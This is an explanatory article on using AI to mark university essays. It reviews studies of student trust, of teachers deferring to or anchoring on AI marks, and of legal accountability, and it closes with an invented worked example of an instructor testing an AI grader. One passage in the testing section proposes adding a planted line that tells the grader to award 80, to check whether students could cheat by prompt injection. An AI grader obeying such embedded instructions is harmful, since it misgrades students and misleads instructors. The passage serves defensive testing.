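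On this view, an AI mark can break the contract even when it is accurate, because the student is also owed a human reader. But an exhausted lecturer who skims forty essays may not give students much attention either. OpRaise notes that AI marking could free academics for small-group teaching, individual mentoring or oral exams, where students might get more of the contact they value. That would depend on how the university used the time saved.

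Staff in the focus groups doubted that universities would use AI well and suspected them of wanting it in order to cut jobs. Students weren't sure that universities offered value for money or treated them fairly. OpRaise concludes that AI marking magnified an existing lack of trust. Participants tolerated differences between human markers more readily than differences between AI systems, and some welcomed human subjectivity as part of academic judgement. Staff, students and the project's advisory board agreed that AI should never determine the final mark.

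These conversations were small, averaging fewer than three people per group, and were all about psychology degrees. They reveal reasons for objecting to AI marking that a survey could miss, but can't show how common those reasons are.

### Trusted but biased, accurate but disliked

Perceived fairness can change without any change in the grading. Both groups in Orgill's experiment used the same grader, so any effect of the information was on students' opinions, not their grades. Some participants in OpRaise's focus groups thought people would have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". Renaming a system might therefore make it more popular without improving its marking.

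Students may also fail to notice errors that raise their grades. Orgill and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that had an automatic grader mark some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Students were less likely to suspect a mistake when the grader marked their answers right, and these errors harmed their learning. An overly generous grader could therefore get few complaints.

Students can be dissatisfied with an AI grader even when it is accurate. In another study that Orgill and colleagues review, a language model graded mathematical proofs about as accurately as people did, and students who used it wrote proofs that scored 11% better. Only about half of these students said they were satisfied with it and that it had helped them improve.

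Gaps between groups are especially hard for students to detect, because each student usually sees only their own marks. Suppose an AI system takes three marks off each of ten second-language writers in a class of forty. Each of them sees a slightly low mark, which could have many causes. Even if all ten suspected a problem and rated the grading 3.4 out of 5 for fairness, while the other thirty rated it 4.2, the class average would still be 4.0.

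Opinions are better evidence of students' experience, such as whether they understood the comments, felt able to appeal or thought anyone had read their work. A specific complaint can also point to an error, which an instructor can check by opening the project. One student in Riahi's study said ChatGPT gave their project 29 out of 68 and marked features as missing that were there, including if/else blocks and the lists behind a drag-and-drop game.

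## Is it enough for an instructor to review the AI's grades?

Most proposals for AI grading have a person, usually an instructor, review the AI's marks before students see them. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the AI's exam totals averaged 0.68 marks above the human totals. The main protection for students near a grade boundary is a rule that a person reviews every grade before it becomes official. Students also prefer human review to marking by AI alone. But review protects them only if reviewers notice and correct wrong marks, and experiments show that reviewers often leave much of the error in place.

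### An experiment with a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece corrected a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, while the rest saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The suggested mark was therefore too harsh for the first group and too generous for the second. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI system.

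The teachers then gave their own mark. The outcome was how far that mark was from the fair one, whether above or below it. A teacher who kept the harsh 5 was 3 points off, and one who raised it to 7 was 1 point off.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
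| Too generous (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With harsh marks, the remaining error was 22% larger when the mark was labeled as AI's. This is the adjusted effect, 0.30, divided by 1.38. The adjustment accounts for differences in the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and locations. Without it, the averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the correct 8, an effect of 0.30 would mean that the AI label led ten more teachers in every hundred to keep the harsh mark.

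The label made no significant difference when the marks were generous. But the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone doesn't show that teachers treat the two kinds of error differently. Goulas and colleagues tested that in a combined analysis and report a significant difference between the two cases.

An article on the higher education site Wonkhe, *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), concluded from the experiment that deference to AI "runs in the direction that hurts students". That fairly describes the label's effect, but under both labels more error remained when the suggested mark was generous. Teachers may find generous mistakes harder to correct, or they may be reluctant to give a mark as low as 2 out of 10.

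The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities, or considered themselves good with technology. In each of these groups, it added 0.44 to 0.53 points to the error from a harsh mark. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between groups are uncertain, but the results don't suggest that people who are comfortable with technology are better at checking it.

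It is unclear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. Yet they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

The experiment was also much simpler than real marking. Each teacher marked one piece of work in an online survey that typically took about seven minutes. A list stated whether each of the five answers was right or wrong, so anyone could work out the fair mark by counting. The experiment therefore measured teachers' willingness to overrule a mark, but a lecturer reviewing an essay must first find the mistake. This probably makes real review less effective, although lecturers may take more care with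 their own students' grades.

The result for harsh marks matters because AI systems tend to mark the best essays harshly, as OpRaise's models did. If the Greek result applies to lecturers, they will be less likely to restore a First when an AI marked the essay down than when a colleague did.

### Anchoring and deference

Two effects can keep a reviewer's grade close to a wrong AI grade. Anchoring is the tendency to stay near any number seen beforehand, whoever produced it. Deference is the extra weight the reviewer gives the number because an AI produced it.

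Goulas and colleagues measured deference but not anchoring, because every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested mark. Suppose teachers without a suggestion would have missed the fair mark of 8 by 0.5 points on average. Seeing a colleague's 5 would then have added about 0.9 points of error and the AI label only another 0.2 or 0.3, so anchoring would be the larger problem. If they would have missed by 1.2 points anyway, the two effects would be about the same size. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, citing a cluster of marks at the "benchmark". If "benchmark" means the fair mark, as it does elsewhere in the paper, that cluster would show that teachers had corrected the error.

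An instructor who doesn't know whether a mark came from an AI can't defer to the AI, but may still anchor on the mark. To avoid anchoring, the instructor has to grade the work before seeing that mark.

A number can affect grading even if it isn't a suggested mark. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers grade the same course paper after reading a fictitious report on how much of it AI had written. The paper averaged 73 out of 100 when the reported AI share was 7%, and 61 when it was 87%. When the report also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red, the averages were 72 and 52, equivalent to a First and a Lower Second on the British scale.

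Part of this drop is defensible, because a teacher who thinks AI wrote a paper has reason to give less credit for originality. But the ratings for logical structure also fell, from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7 without highlighting, and the structure of a text is the same whoever wrote it. Du and colleagues used only one paper and chose extreme percentages, so real reports may have smaller effects. Still, an instructor who uses an AI detector should mark the work before opening the report.

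### Which errors do reviewers catch?

People checking AI output catch slips more easily than mistakes of interpretation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as an emission. Marking an essay depends heavily on interpretation, so a reviewer may notice that the marks for each criterion don't add up to the total but miss that the AI undervalued the argument.

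Participants also reported fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure themselves. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Grading software could create the same problem if an instructor can accept a mark with one click but has to write a justification to change it.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't help. People sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants checked later suggestions no differently whether the first three were all correct or all wrong, so an AI system's early mistakes may not make a reviewer more careful.

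Experienced reviewers are less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but they still sometimes do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. If the radiologists had ignored the suggestions, each group's two figures should have been similar, provided the images were equally difficult.

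Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with the AI. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking each question required, and they were right in only 29.4% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. A university therefore can't judge reviewers by how many marks they change, because someone who changes many may be making them worse, and a lack of changes may reflect either carelessness or accurate marks.

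### When AI support improves marking

AI support can help less experienced markers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. They then saw scores and explanations from a system built on an older language model, and could revise their own scores. The table shows their average agreement (QWK) with the official marks:

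| | Marking alone | After seeing the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The AI system by itself | 0.73 | – |

The trainees improved significantly, while the experienced teachers' smaller gain could be due to chance. But the trainees would have agreed even more closely with the official marks if they had copied the AI's scores. They may therefore have improved by moving towards the AI's more accurate scores, not by judging the essays better. Developers had trained the system on marks from the same exams, so an instructor using a general-purpose chatbot might get less accurate suggestions. Some of the gain could also have come from taking a second look, since no group did so without the AI.

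In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested AI support in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each rubric item, the software highlighted the relevant sentences in an essay, judged whether the student had met the criterion and drafted a comment. It left the score and the final comment blank, so the teaching assistants had to fill them in. Students who received this feedback improved their drafts more than those whose assistants worked without AI. However, a GPT-4o scorer built on the same method as the feedback software rated the drafts, and the two groups did about equally well on a later test that people marked.

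The assistants' scores were also more consistent with each other when they used the software. They may have applied the rubric more carefully or all moved towards the same suggestions. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same suggestion can make their work look better than it is. The assistants' final judgements matched the AI's on 88.7% of rubric items, while an expert who marked 60 essays agreed with the AI scorer on 84.6%. The difference is consistent with slight anchoring, but the two figures come from different sets of essays.

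According to Lu and colleagues, the assistants found it easy to correct AI judgements that were too strict and harder to notice ones that were too lenient. An assistant who sees a point in the essay that the AI marked as missing knows at once that the AI is wrong, but has less reason to look for a point that the AI marked as present. This seems to contradict the Greek experiment, but the teachers there had a list of right and wrong answers, which made both kinds of error equally visible.

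### The cost of a proper review

Williamson writes in Ofqual's working paper that there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every AI mark, and that a person who reviews more quickly may skip the thinking that marking requires.

Suppose a lecturer has 60 essays that each take 20 minutes to mark, or 20 hours in all. An AI marks them first and puts 20 in the wrong grade band. The lecturer then spends five minutes checking each essay, which takes five hours. If this review catches half the errors, ten students still get the wrong band. The lecturer can't tell which essays the AI got wrong, so finding the remaining errors would require reading all 60 properly. That would take the full 20 hours, and the AI's marks might still influence the lecturer's.

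Few studies have measured marking time, and their results are mixed. In Lu and colleagues' course, grading took about as long with AI suggestions as without them, although the assistants wrote much more feedback with AI (an average of 286 words per essay, compared with 157). Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, report that marking trainee teachers' portfolios, which normally takes three to four hours each, took less time with AI support. The study had only six assessors, who marked different portfolios with and without AI, so the researchers don't claim that AI caused the saving. AI may well save more time on a long portfolio than on an essay, because assessors have to search many documents for evidence.

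An instructor can also use AI to save time on comments without letting it influence the grade. In a field experiment reported in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants received an AI draft of the feedback only after they had finished grading. The draft therefore could not anchor the grade, although it could still contain mistakes.

For exams, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's mark when it gives full credit and having people mark mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. This would save time on answers with a clear standard of correctness. However, people might catch a right answer that the AI marked down but would never see a wrong answer that it gave full marks, so most of the remaining errors would be marks that were too high. These would disadvantage other students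 if the course ranked them against each other. Williamson also warns that whenever people mark only some of the answers, the two sets of students are in practice marked by slightly different criteria, unless the questions have objective answers.

### Three ways to combine human and AI marking

An instructor can review marks that the AI has already given, mark in parallel with the AI and combine the results, or use the AI only to identify human marks that need a second look. In the last two arrangements, the instructor marks first without seeing the AI's mark, which avoids anchoring. For the class of 60 essays, they compare as follows:

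| Arrangement | Human marking time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quick review of AI marks | 5 hours | The reviewer misses errors and may anchor on the AI's marks |
| Full review of AI marks | 20 hours | The reviewer may still anchor, and there is no saving |
| Parallel marking, averaging the two marks | About 24 hours | The AI's biases affect every grade |
| Human marks, with AI flagging some for a second look | About 24 hours | Errors that the person and the AI share go unnoticed |

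The extra four hours in the last two rows are for rereading essays on which the marks differ widely.

Averaging two marks can reduce random error, but the average includes half of any bias in the AI's mark. If a human marker gives an essay 75 and the AI gives it 63, as OpRaise's results would predict, the average is 69 and the student loses a First. If the AI's mark only triggers a second look, the 75 stands unless another person disagrees with it.

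A rough calculation shows how useful such flags could be. Suppose the human marker's errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 5, and the two sets of errors are independent. The marks would then differ by about 5 on average, much as they did at Cambridge and Nottingham. The human mark would be wrong by more than 6 marks for about 8 of the 60 essays. If the lecturer reread every essay on which the two marks differed by more than 8, they would reread about 13 essays, including about 4 of those 8, compared with only about 2 if the 13 were chosen at random.

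So the flags would be about twice as good as chance but would still miss half of the worst errors. In practice, compression would also make the AI flag many First-class essays whose human marks were correct. A second reader who knew the AI had given one of these essays a 63 might anchor on it, so the second reader should mark the essay without seeing the AI's mark or the original human mark.

This arrangement is the easiest of the three to defend for a high-stakes essay. It can make the grades more accurate, but it adds to the instructor's workload. According to Williamson, Ofqual particularly supports research on using AI to check the quality of human marking. A quick review of AI marks is easier to defend for low-stakes work with clear right answers, where the AI makes fewer errors and a reviewer can spot them more easily.

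### Who answers for the grade?

Ofqual's bar on AI as the sole or primary marker covers school and vocational qualifications in England, such as GCSEs and A levels, but not university degrees. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement would be enough, including whether experts who monitor the statistics of AI marks without reading students' answers would count as human reviewers.

In England and Wales, a university that relies on AI marks could weaken its defence against student complaints. Students can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering matters of academic judgement. The OIA defines these as matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". It can't decide that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58, but it can examine the facts of a case and whether the process was fair.

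Jim Dickinson argues in the Wonkhe article that who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. If a lecturer accepted an AI's mark of 58 without forming a view of the essay, a student could argue that nobody had exercised academic judgement. This is plausible but largely untested. In a case summary from July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA considered it reasonable to trust the marker's description of the process over an AI detection tool's result. A marker who had used AI would have to give a different account, and a record of the mark they chose before seeing the AI's mark would then be useful evidence.

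What the human reviewer does also matters under European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but someone who consents can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A final degree result could plausibly be significant enough, while a weekly quiz grade probably isn't.

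An instructor's approval may not be enough to take a grade outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An AI grade that an instructor almost always accepts might also count, though it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to grading. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of these rules but kept a similar test of whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement".

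The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their developers have to manage risks and document how the systems work, and the institutions that use them have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, these people also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

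The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a university should check the current consolidated text for the date.

The Act also exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision. Its recitals give the example of software that checks whether any grades a teacher has already given depart from that teacher's usual pattern. A university that uses AI only to flag human marks for a second look might therefore avoid some of the duties that apply when AI proposes the marks, provided the system doesn't profile individual students.

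## What should an instructor check before accepting AI grades?

The same AI systems performed very differently at three British universities, so OpRaise advises institutions to test a system on their own assignments before using it. An instructor can run a small version of this test:

1. Fix the rubric, the prompt and the model version, and write down the rules for the final decision.
2. Mark about 30 essays without seeing the AI's marks.
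3. Compare the two sets of marks.
4. Reread the essays on which they differ most.
5. Compare groups of students, if the law allows this use of their data.
6. Have the AI mark some essays again, first unchanged and then with one feature altered.
7. Apply the rules.
8. Tell students what the AI does, and let them appeal to a person.

The example in this section, including all its figures, is invented. It is a history module with 120 essays that each take 20 minutes to mark. The rubric gives marks for argument and evidence but not for language.

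### Fixing the system and the rules

An instructor should save the exact prompt, the rubric and the name of the model version, because the test result applies only to that combination. A chat app may switch to a newer model without notice, but developer interfaces often let users request a particular version. The university must also allow the tool to process student work. OpRaise tested only systems that met the strictest privacy requirements.

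Any experiments with the prompt should use essays other than the test essays, such as last year's. If the instructor rewords the prompt until the AI's marks match the 30 test marks, the prompt may work only for those essays and may reproduce any mistakes the instructor made in marking them. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* similarly tells developers to evaluate a scoring system on work they didn't use to build it.

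The instructor in the example sets these rules:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Use the AI as a second opinion on the instructor's marks | QWK is at least 0.70 on the randomly chosen essays, and no irrelevant change moves the mark by more than 1 on average |
| Use it for feedback only | It fails the first rule, but its comments contain a serious mistake on no more than one essay in ten |
| Reject it | It fails both |

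A sample of 30 essays can show that an AI system marks badly, but it is too small to show that the system marks well enough to work alone, so even a good result does not justify using the AI's marks as the grades. ETS recommends that everyone involved agree on thresholds before the evaluation, so that nobody can choose a threshold to suit the result.

### Choosing the 30 essays

The instructor needs 30 essays, 20 of them drawn at random from the whole class. The other ten are the three the AI marked highest, the three it marked lowest and four it placed within one mark of 60 or 70, where a small error can change the grade band. A colleague or a spreadsheet should pick the essays and shuffle them, because an instructor who knew that an essay was among the AI's top three could roughly guess its mark and might anchor on it.

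The random essays matter because AI systems tend to compress marks. Suppose 12 essays in the class deserve a First, but the AI gives only four of them a First and marks the other eight in the 60s. An instructor who read only the AI's highest, lowest and borderline essays could easily miss all eight. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of the eight about 78% of the time. Finding one would show that checking the AI's top marks isn't enough to protect the best students.

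Only the random essays should go into the averages and correlations. Adding the other ten would raise the correlation in this class from 0.50 to about 0.6, because very high and very low marks are easier to put in the right order.

### Comparing the marks

For the 20 random essays, the instructor's marks average 62 with a standard deviation of 8, and the AI's average 64 with a standard deviation of 5. The differences between the two marks have a standard deviation of 7. The bands compare as follows:

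| Instructor's band | AI: First | AI: Upper Second | AI: Lower Second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Upper Second | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Lower Second | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 |

The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the AI's bands and the instructor's is 0.53. The AI chose the instructor's band for 11 essays, only two more than if it had given every essay an Upper Second. It gave a lower band to two of the three students who had Firsts from the instructor.

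With only 20 essays, most of the results are very uncertain:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI average minus instructor's average | +2.0 | −1.3 to +5.3 |
| AI spread as a share of the instructor's | 0.63 | 0.41 to 0.95 |
| Rank correlation | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.78 |
| Same band | 55% | 34% to 74% |

The AI may be five marks too generous or one mark too harsh, so the instructor shouldn't just take two marks off every essay. The compression is also uncertain, because the interval includes 0.84, a ratio that errors in the instructor's marks alone could produce.

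### Rereading the largest disagreements

Five of the 30 essays have marks more than ten apart. The instructor rereads them against the rubric:

| Essay | Instructor | AI | What the instructor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (random) | 74 | 61 | An original argument in chatty prose, which still deserves 74 |
| 52 (random) | 51 | 65 | A fluent answer to a different question |
| 88 (random) | 55 | 67 | Two pages of evidence that the instructor had overlooked, worth 62 in all |
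| 103 (among the AI's lowest) | 66 | 51 | The upload had cut off the second half |
| 31 (among the AI's highest) | 64 | 76 | A long, tidy summary with little argument |

The instructor can easily fix the upload error by comparing the length of every file with what the AI received and resubmitting the incomplete ones. Essay 52 is a bigger problem because nobody can tell which of the 90 unread essays also miss the question. Williamson asks whether a person would have to re-mark every response if a sample contained an inappropriate AI mark that nobody could explain. For essays like these, that seems to be the only fair option.

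Student 88 should get the corrected mark of 62, but the comparison with the AI should keep the original 55. The instructor has reread only the essays on which the AI disagreed. If the comparison used marks corrected towards the AI's, agreement would look better, but any mistakes that the instructor and the AI share would go unnoticed.

### What a small sample misses

Forty students in the class write in a second language, and seven of them are in the random sample. Relative to the instructor's marks, the AI's marks for these seven are about 3 marks lower than its marks for the other students. The margin of error is 6.9 marks, so the real gap could be anywhere from about 10 marks against second-language writers to 4 in their favour.

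The margin depends on the number of essays and on how much the differences between AI and human marks vary. If *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, then:

$$\text{margin for the average} = t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{margin for a group gap} = t \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here *n* is the number of essays, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers in each group, and *t* is a multiplier of about 2 for a 95% confidence interval. With *s* = 7, 30 random essays give a margin of 2.045 × 7 / √30, or 2.6 marks. Comparing 10 of those students with the other 20 gives a margin of about 5.6. Larger samples narrow the margins slowly:

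| Random essays | Margin for the average difference | Margin for the gap between a third of the students and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 120 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

These margins apply to essays of this kind in general. The margins for this class's average are somewhat narrower, because the sample is a sizeable share of the 120.

Small samples also miss rare errors. Even if none of the 20 random essays had a serious error, up to 14% of such essays could have one, or about 17 students in a class of 120.

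An instructor therefore can't establish that an AI system treats groups equally, and may not be allowed to try. UK and EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about ethnicity and health, so the university should decide who may use this information and for what purpose. Guessing students' backgrounds from their names is no substitute for this information. OpRaise also says universities should check that AI marking complies with their duties under the Equality Act, Britain's main anti-discrimination law.

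### Changing one thing at a time

An instructor can learn more by altering essays than by comparing groups. The instructor takes ten essays from the sample and has the AI mark each again in a new chat. Then the instructor changes one feature at a time, always starting from the original essay:

| Change | Average change in the AI's mark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | −0.5 to +0.7 |
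| A different student name | +0.2 | −0.5 to +0.9 |
| 300 words that repeat earlier points | +1.6 | +0.2 to +3.0 |
| Unidiomatic phrasing | −3.0 | −4.4 to −1.6 |

These intervals are much narrower than the one for the group gap, even with only ten essays, because each essay is compared with itself. Differences in quality between essays and errors in the instructor's marks therefore don't affect the result.

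The AI takes off three marks for phrasing that the rubric doesn't grade. This could explain the three-mark gap for second-language writers, but it doesn't prove that the gap is real. The instructor's imitation of second-language writing may differ from what students write, and a colleague should confirm that the altered essays still make the same argument. The name test covers only the names the instructor tried.

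ETS recommends testing scoring systems with atypical responses, such as blank or off-topic ones. An instructor could submit a blank page, an essay on another subject and a copy of the question, none of which should get a normal mark. The instructor could also take an ordinary essay and add a line telling the grader to award 80. If this version gets a much higher mark than the original, students could cheat by doing the same.

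### Published thresholds and where they come from

The 0.70 in the instructor's rules comes from large testing programmes. These are the most common thresholds for automated scores:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between automated and human marks | At least 0.70 |
| Drop in QWK compared with two human markers | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised difference between the averages | Less than 0.15 |

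ETS says the usual limit on the standardised difference for groups of students is 0.10 or 0.15. The thresholds come from a 2012 framework by David Williamson, Xi and Breyer (not the Williamson who wrote Ofqual's paper). *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains that a correlation of 0.70 means the automated scores account for roughly half the variation in human marks, since 0.7² is 0.49. ETS adds that 0.70 is also a common minimum for the reliability of human markers, and that experience suggests such criteria have prevented serious problems.

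These are reasons for a convention, but they don't show that a system at 0.70 is accurate enough to decide a student's grade. Ofqual's paper points out that the 2012 framework was mainly for automated marks used alongside human ones, and that its creators suggested stricter criteria for a system that marks alone.

ETS now prefers a measure called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It compares the AI's errors with those from giving everyone the average mark, and allows for errors in the human marks:

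$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between AI mark and deserved mark}}{\text{variance of the deserved marks}}$$

In the history class, the average squared difference between the AI's marks and the instructor's is 7² + 2² = 53. If the instructor's marks have a reliability of 0.7, their variance of 64 consists of 44.8 from real differences between essays and 19.2 from marking errors. Subtracting the instructor's errors leaves 53 − 19.2 = 33.8 for the AI, so PRMSE is 1 − 33.8/44.8, or about 0.25. ETS treats 0.70 as the usual minimum and suggests 0.95 for a system that directly replaces a human marker. To calculate PRMSE, an instructor needs a second human marker for at least some essays, because the reliability of 0.7 would otherwise be a guess.

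The measures can also give conflicting results. Casabianca and colleagues found a test question with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference between the average marks, which would normally be acceptable, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

The limit on how far a system's agreement can fall below human agreement is too lenient when human markers disagree a lot. If two human markers have a QWK of 0.50, a system with 0.41 would pass. ETS reports that when human markers' QWK is below 0.60, the engines it trains on their marks are nearly always too inaccurate to use. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that agreement thresholds may allow too much marking error as the number of written questions grows.

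A threshold that works for one question in a long test may be too low for an essay that decides a whole grade, as in the history module. Casabianca and colleagues added random errors to an engine's scores for one question on an English test with 11,532 test takers, until QWK with the human scores fell from 0.90 to 0.57. On the full test, where the question was worth less than 5% of the marks, 97% of test takers still got the same performance level as with human scoring. On a shortened version, where it was worth almost 9%, 90% did.

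An instructor also has too few essays to apply the limit on the standardised difference. In the history class, that limit of 0.15 standard deviations is 1.2 marks. Measuring the average difference to within 1.2 marks takes about 130 randomly chosen essays, more than the class has.

Most of these thresholds also predate chatbots. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that generative AI needs more evidence than feature-based engines do, because it is less transparent and less consistent.

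ETS says that thresholds are checkpoints and shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to use a system. In one of its case studies, an engine for five short-answer questions had standardised differences of 0.12 and 0.145 for racial or ethnic groups on two questions, both below 0.15. The testing programme accepted the 0.12 difference because the group was small and a review of the question found no fairness problem. It dropped the question with the 0.145 difference because the group was large, its wording might cause problems and the engine had performed poorly on it overall.

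### Making the decision

The AI in the history module does not meet the rule for use as a second opinion, because its QWK is 0.53 and students lose three marks for unidiomatic phrasing. Automated scores used as a second opinion must also meet a high standard. ETS warns that if they agree poorly with human marks, checking against them will miss bad human marks and flag good ones.

The instructor then checks the AI's comments on ten essays and finds a serious mistake in only one, so the AI may draft feedback. The prompt should limit the length of the feedback, since the AI feedback in OpRaise's study was three to eight times longer than the human feedback. The instructor still has to mark the other 90 essays and check the AI's comments on them.

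The test might add only a day of work, for rereading five essays, writing the altered versions and checking the comments. Marking the 30 essays takes another ten hours, but the instructor would have had to mark them anyway.

A small test can also give the wrong answer. If the true correlation between the AI's marks and the instructor's is 0.5, about one in ten random samples of 20 will show 0.7 or more by chance. If it is 0.8, about one in six will show less than 0.7. QWK is similarly unreliable in small samples. It makes sense to require the AI to pass several checks, because students lose marks if the instructor accepts a bad system, whereas rejecting a good one only takes up the instructor's time.

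### Telling students and hearing appeals

According to Williamson, assessment experts strongly agree that students should know when AI scores their work. Before students submit, the instructor should tell them which tool the course uses, what it does and who decides the mark. In the history module, the instructor would say that a person marks every essay and that AI drafts comments for the instructor to check.

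An appeal should go to someone who rereads the essay without seeing the earlier marks. OpRaise notes that any use of AI in marking may require changes to appeal procedures. But appeals can't replace the other checks. Students rarely appeal against a mark that is too high, and a student who should have got a 74 may be content with a 61.

Telling students that a machine will score their work can also change how they write. Williamson cites a warning from the 2012 framework that they are likely to focus on what the machine can measure. A system tested on last year's essays, whose writers expected a human reader, may therefore perform worse on this year's, which is another reason to repeat the test after the course starts using the system.

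### What to leave to the department and the vendor

Some of these checks need more essays, more data or more control over the system than an instructor has:

| Who | What to check |
|---|---|
| Instructor | Whether the marks fit the rubric, why the largest disagreements arose, and whether names, length or phrasing affect the mark |
| Department or university | Gaps between groups, agreement between human markers, and performance after each change of model |
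| Vendor | Accuracy for each group in large samples, and the handling of blank, copied or manipulative submissions |

Measuring a gap between two groups to within 1.2 marks would take about 260 students in each group, so a department can combine essays from several modules and years. It should also look at each module separately. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) describes an example procedure for measuring bias against multilingual students.

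ai@cam, the University of Cambridge programme behind OpRaise, recommends continuous monitoring because a system's performance can change. This requires a steady supply of human marks. OpRaise warns that once a university has moved staff and money away from marking, it may struggle to collect good human marks or to return to human marking.

A large testing programme can check automated scores much more extensively than an instructor can. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a trained engine that scored 9.7 million answers to reading and writing questions. People re-marked about 28% of the answers without seeing the engine's score, and their mark was final. These included a random sample of about a tenth of all answers, as well as answers on which the engine had low confidence. The vendor also sent the agency daily reports on the engine's performance.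 The random sample had at least 30,000 answers for every question, a thousand times as many as an instructor could mark for a similar check.

A university that buys a grading tool can ask its vendor for similar evidence. It should also require the vendor to announce model changes in advance, because instructors and departments can't retest a system if they don't know it has changed. Williamson suggests that AI marking is more viable where the same kind of task recurs with similar candidates, which makes it worth gathering this much evidence. AI marking is poorly suited to an essay question that an instructor sets only once.

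### A short-answer quiz needs fewer checks

Suppose the same 120 students take a quiz with ten factual questions worth two marks each. The rubric is an answer key, so most disagreements over marks have a right answer, and the instructor can correct many errors for the whole class at once.

The instructor finalizes the model, the prompt and the answer key, then marks all the answers of 20 random students without seeing the AI's marks. At 15 seconds each, the 200 answers take 50 minutes. The sample does not need extra high-scoring, low-scoring or borderline students. The important results are how many answers the AI marked wrongly and on which questions, while the spread of marks matters little.

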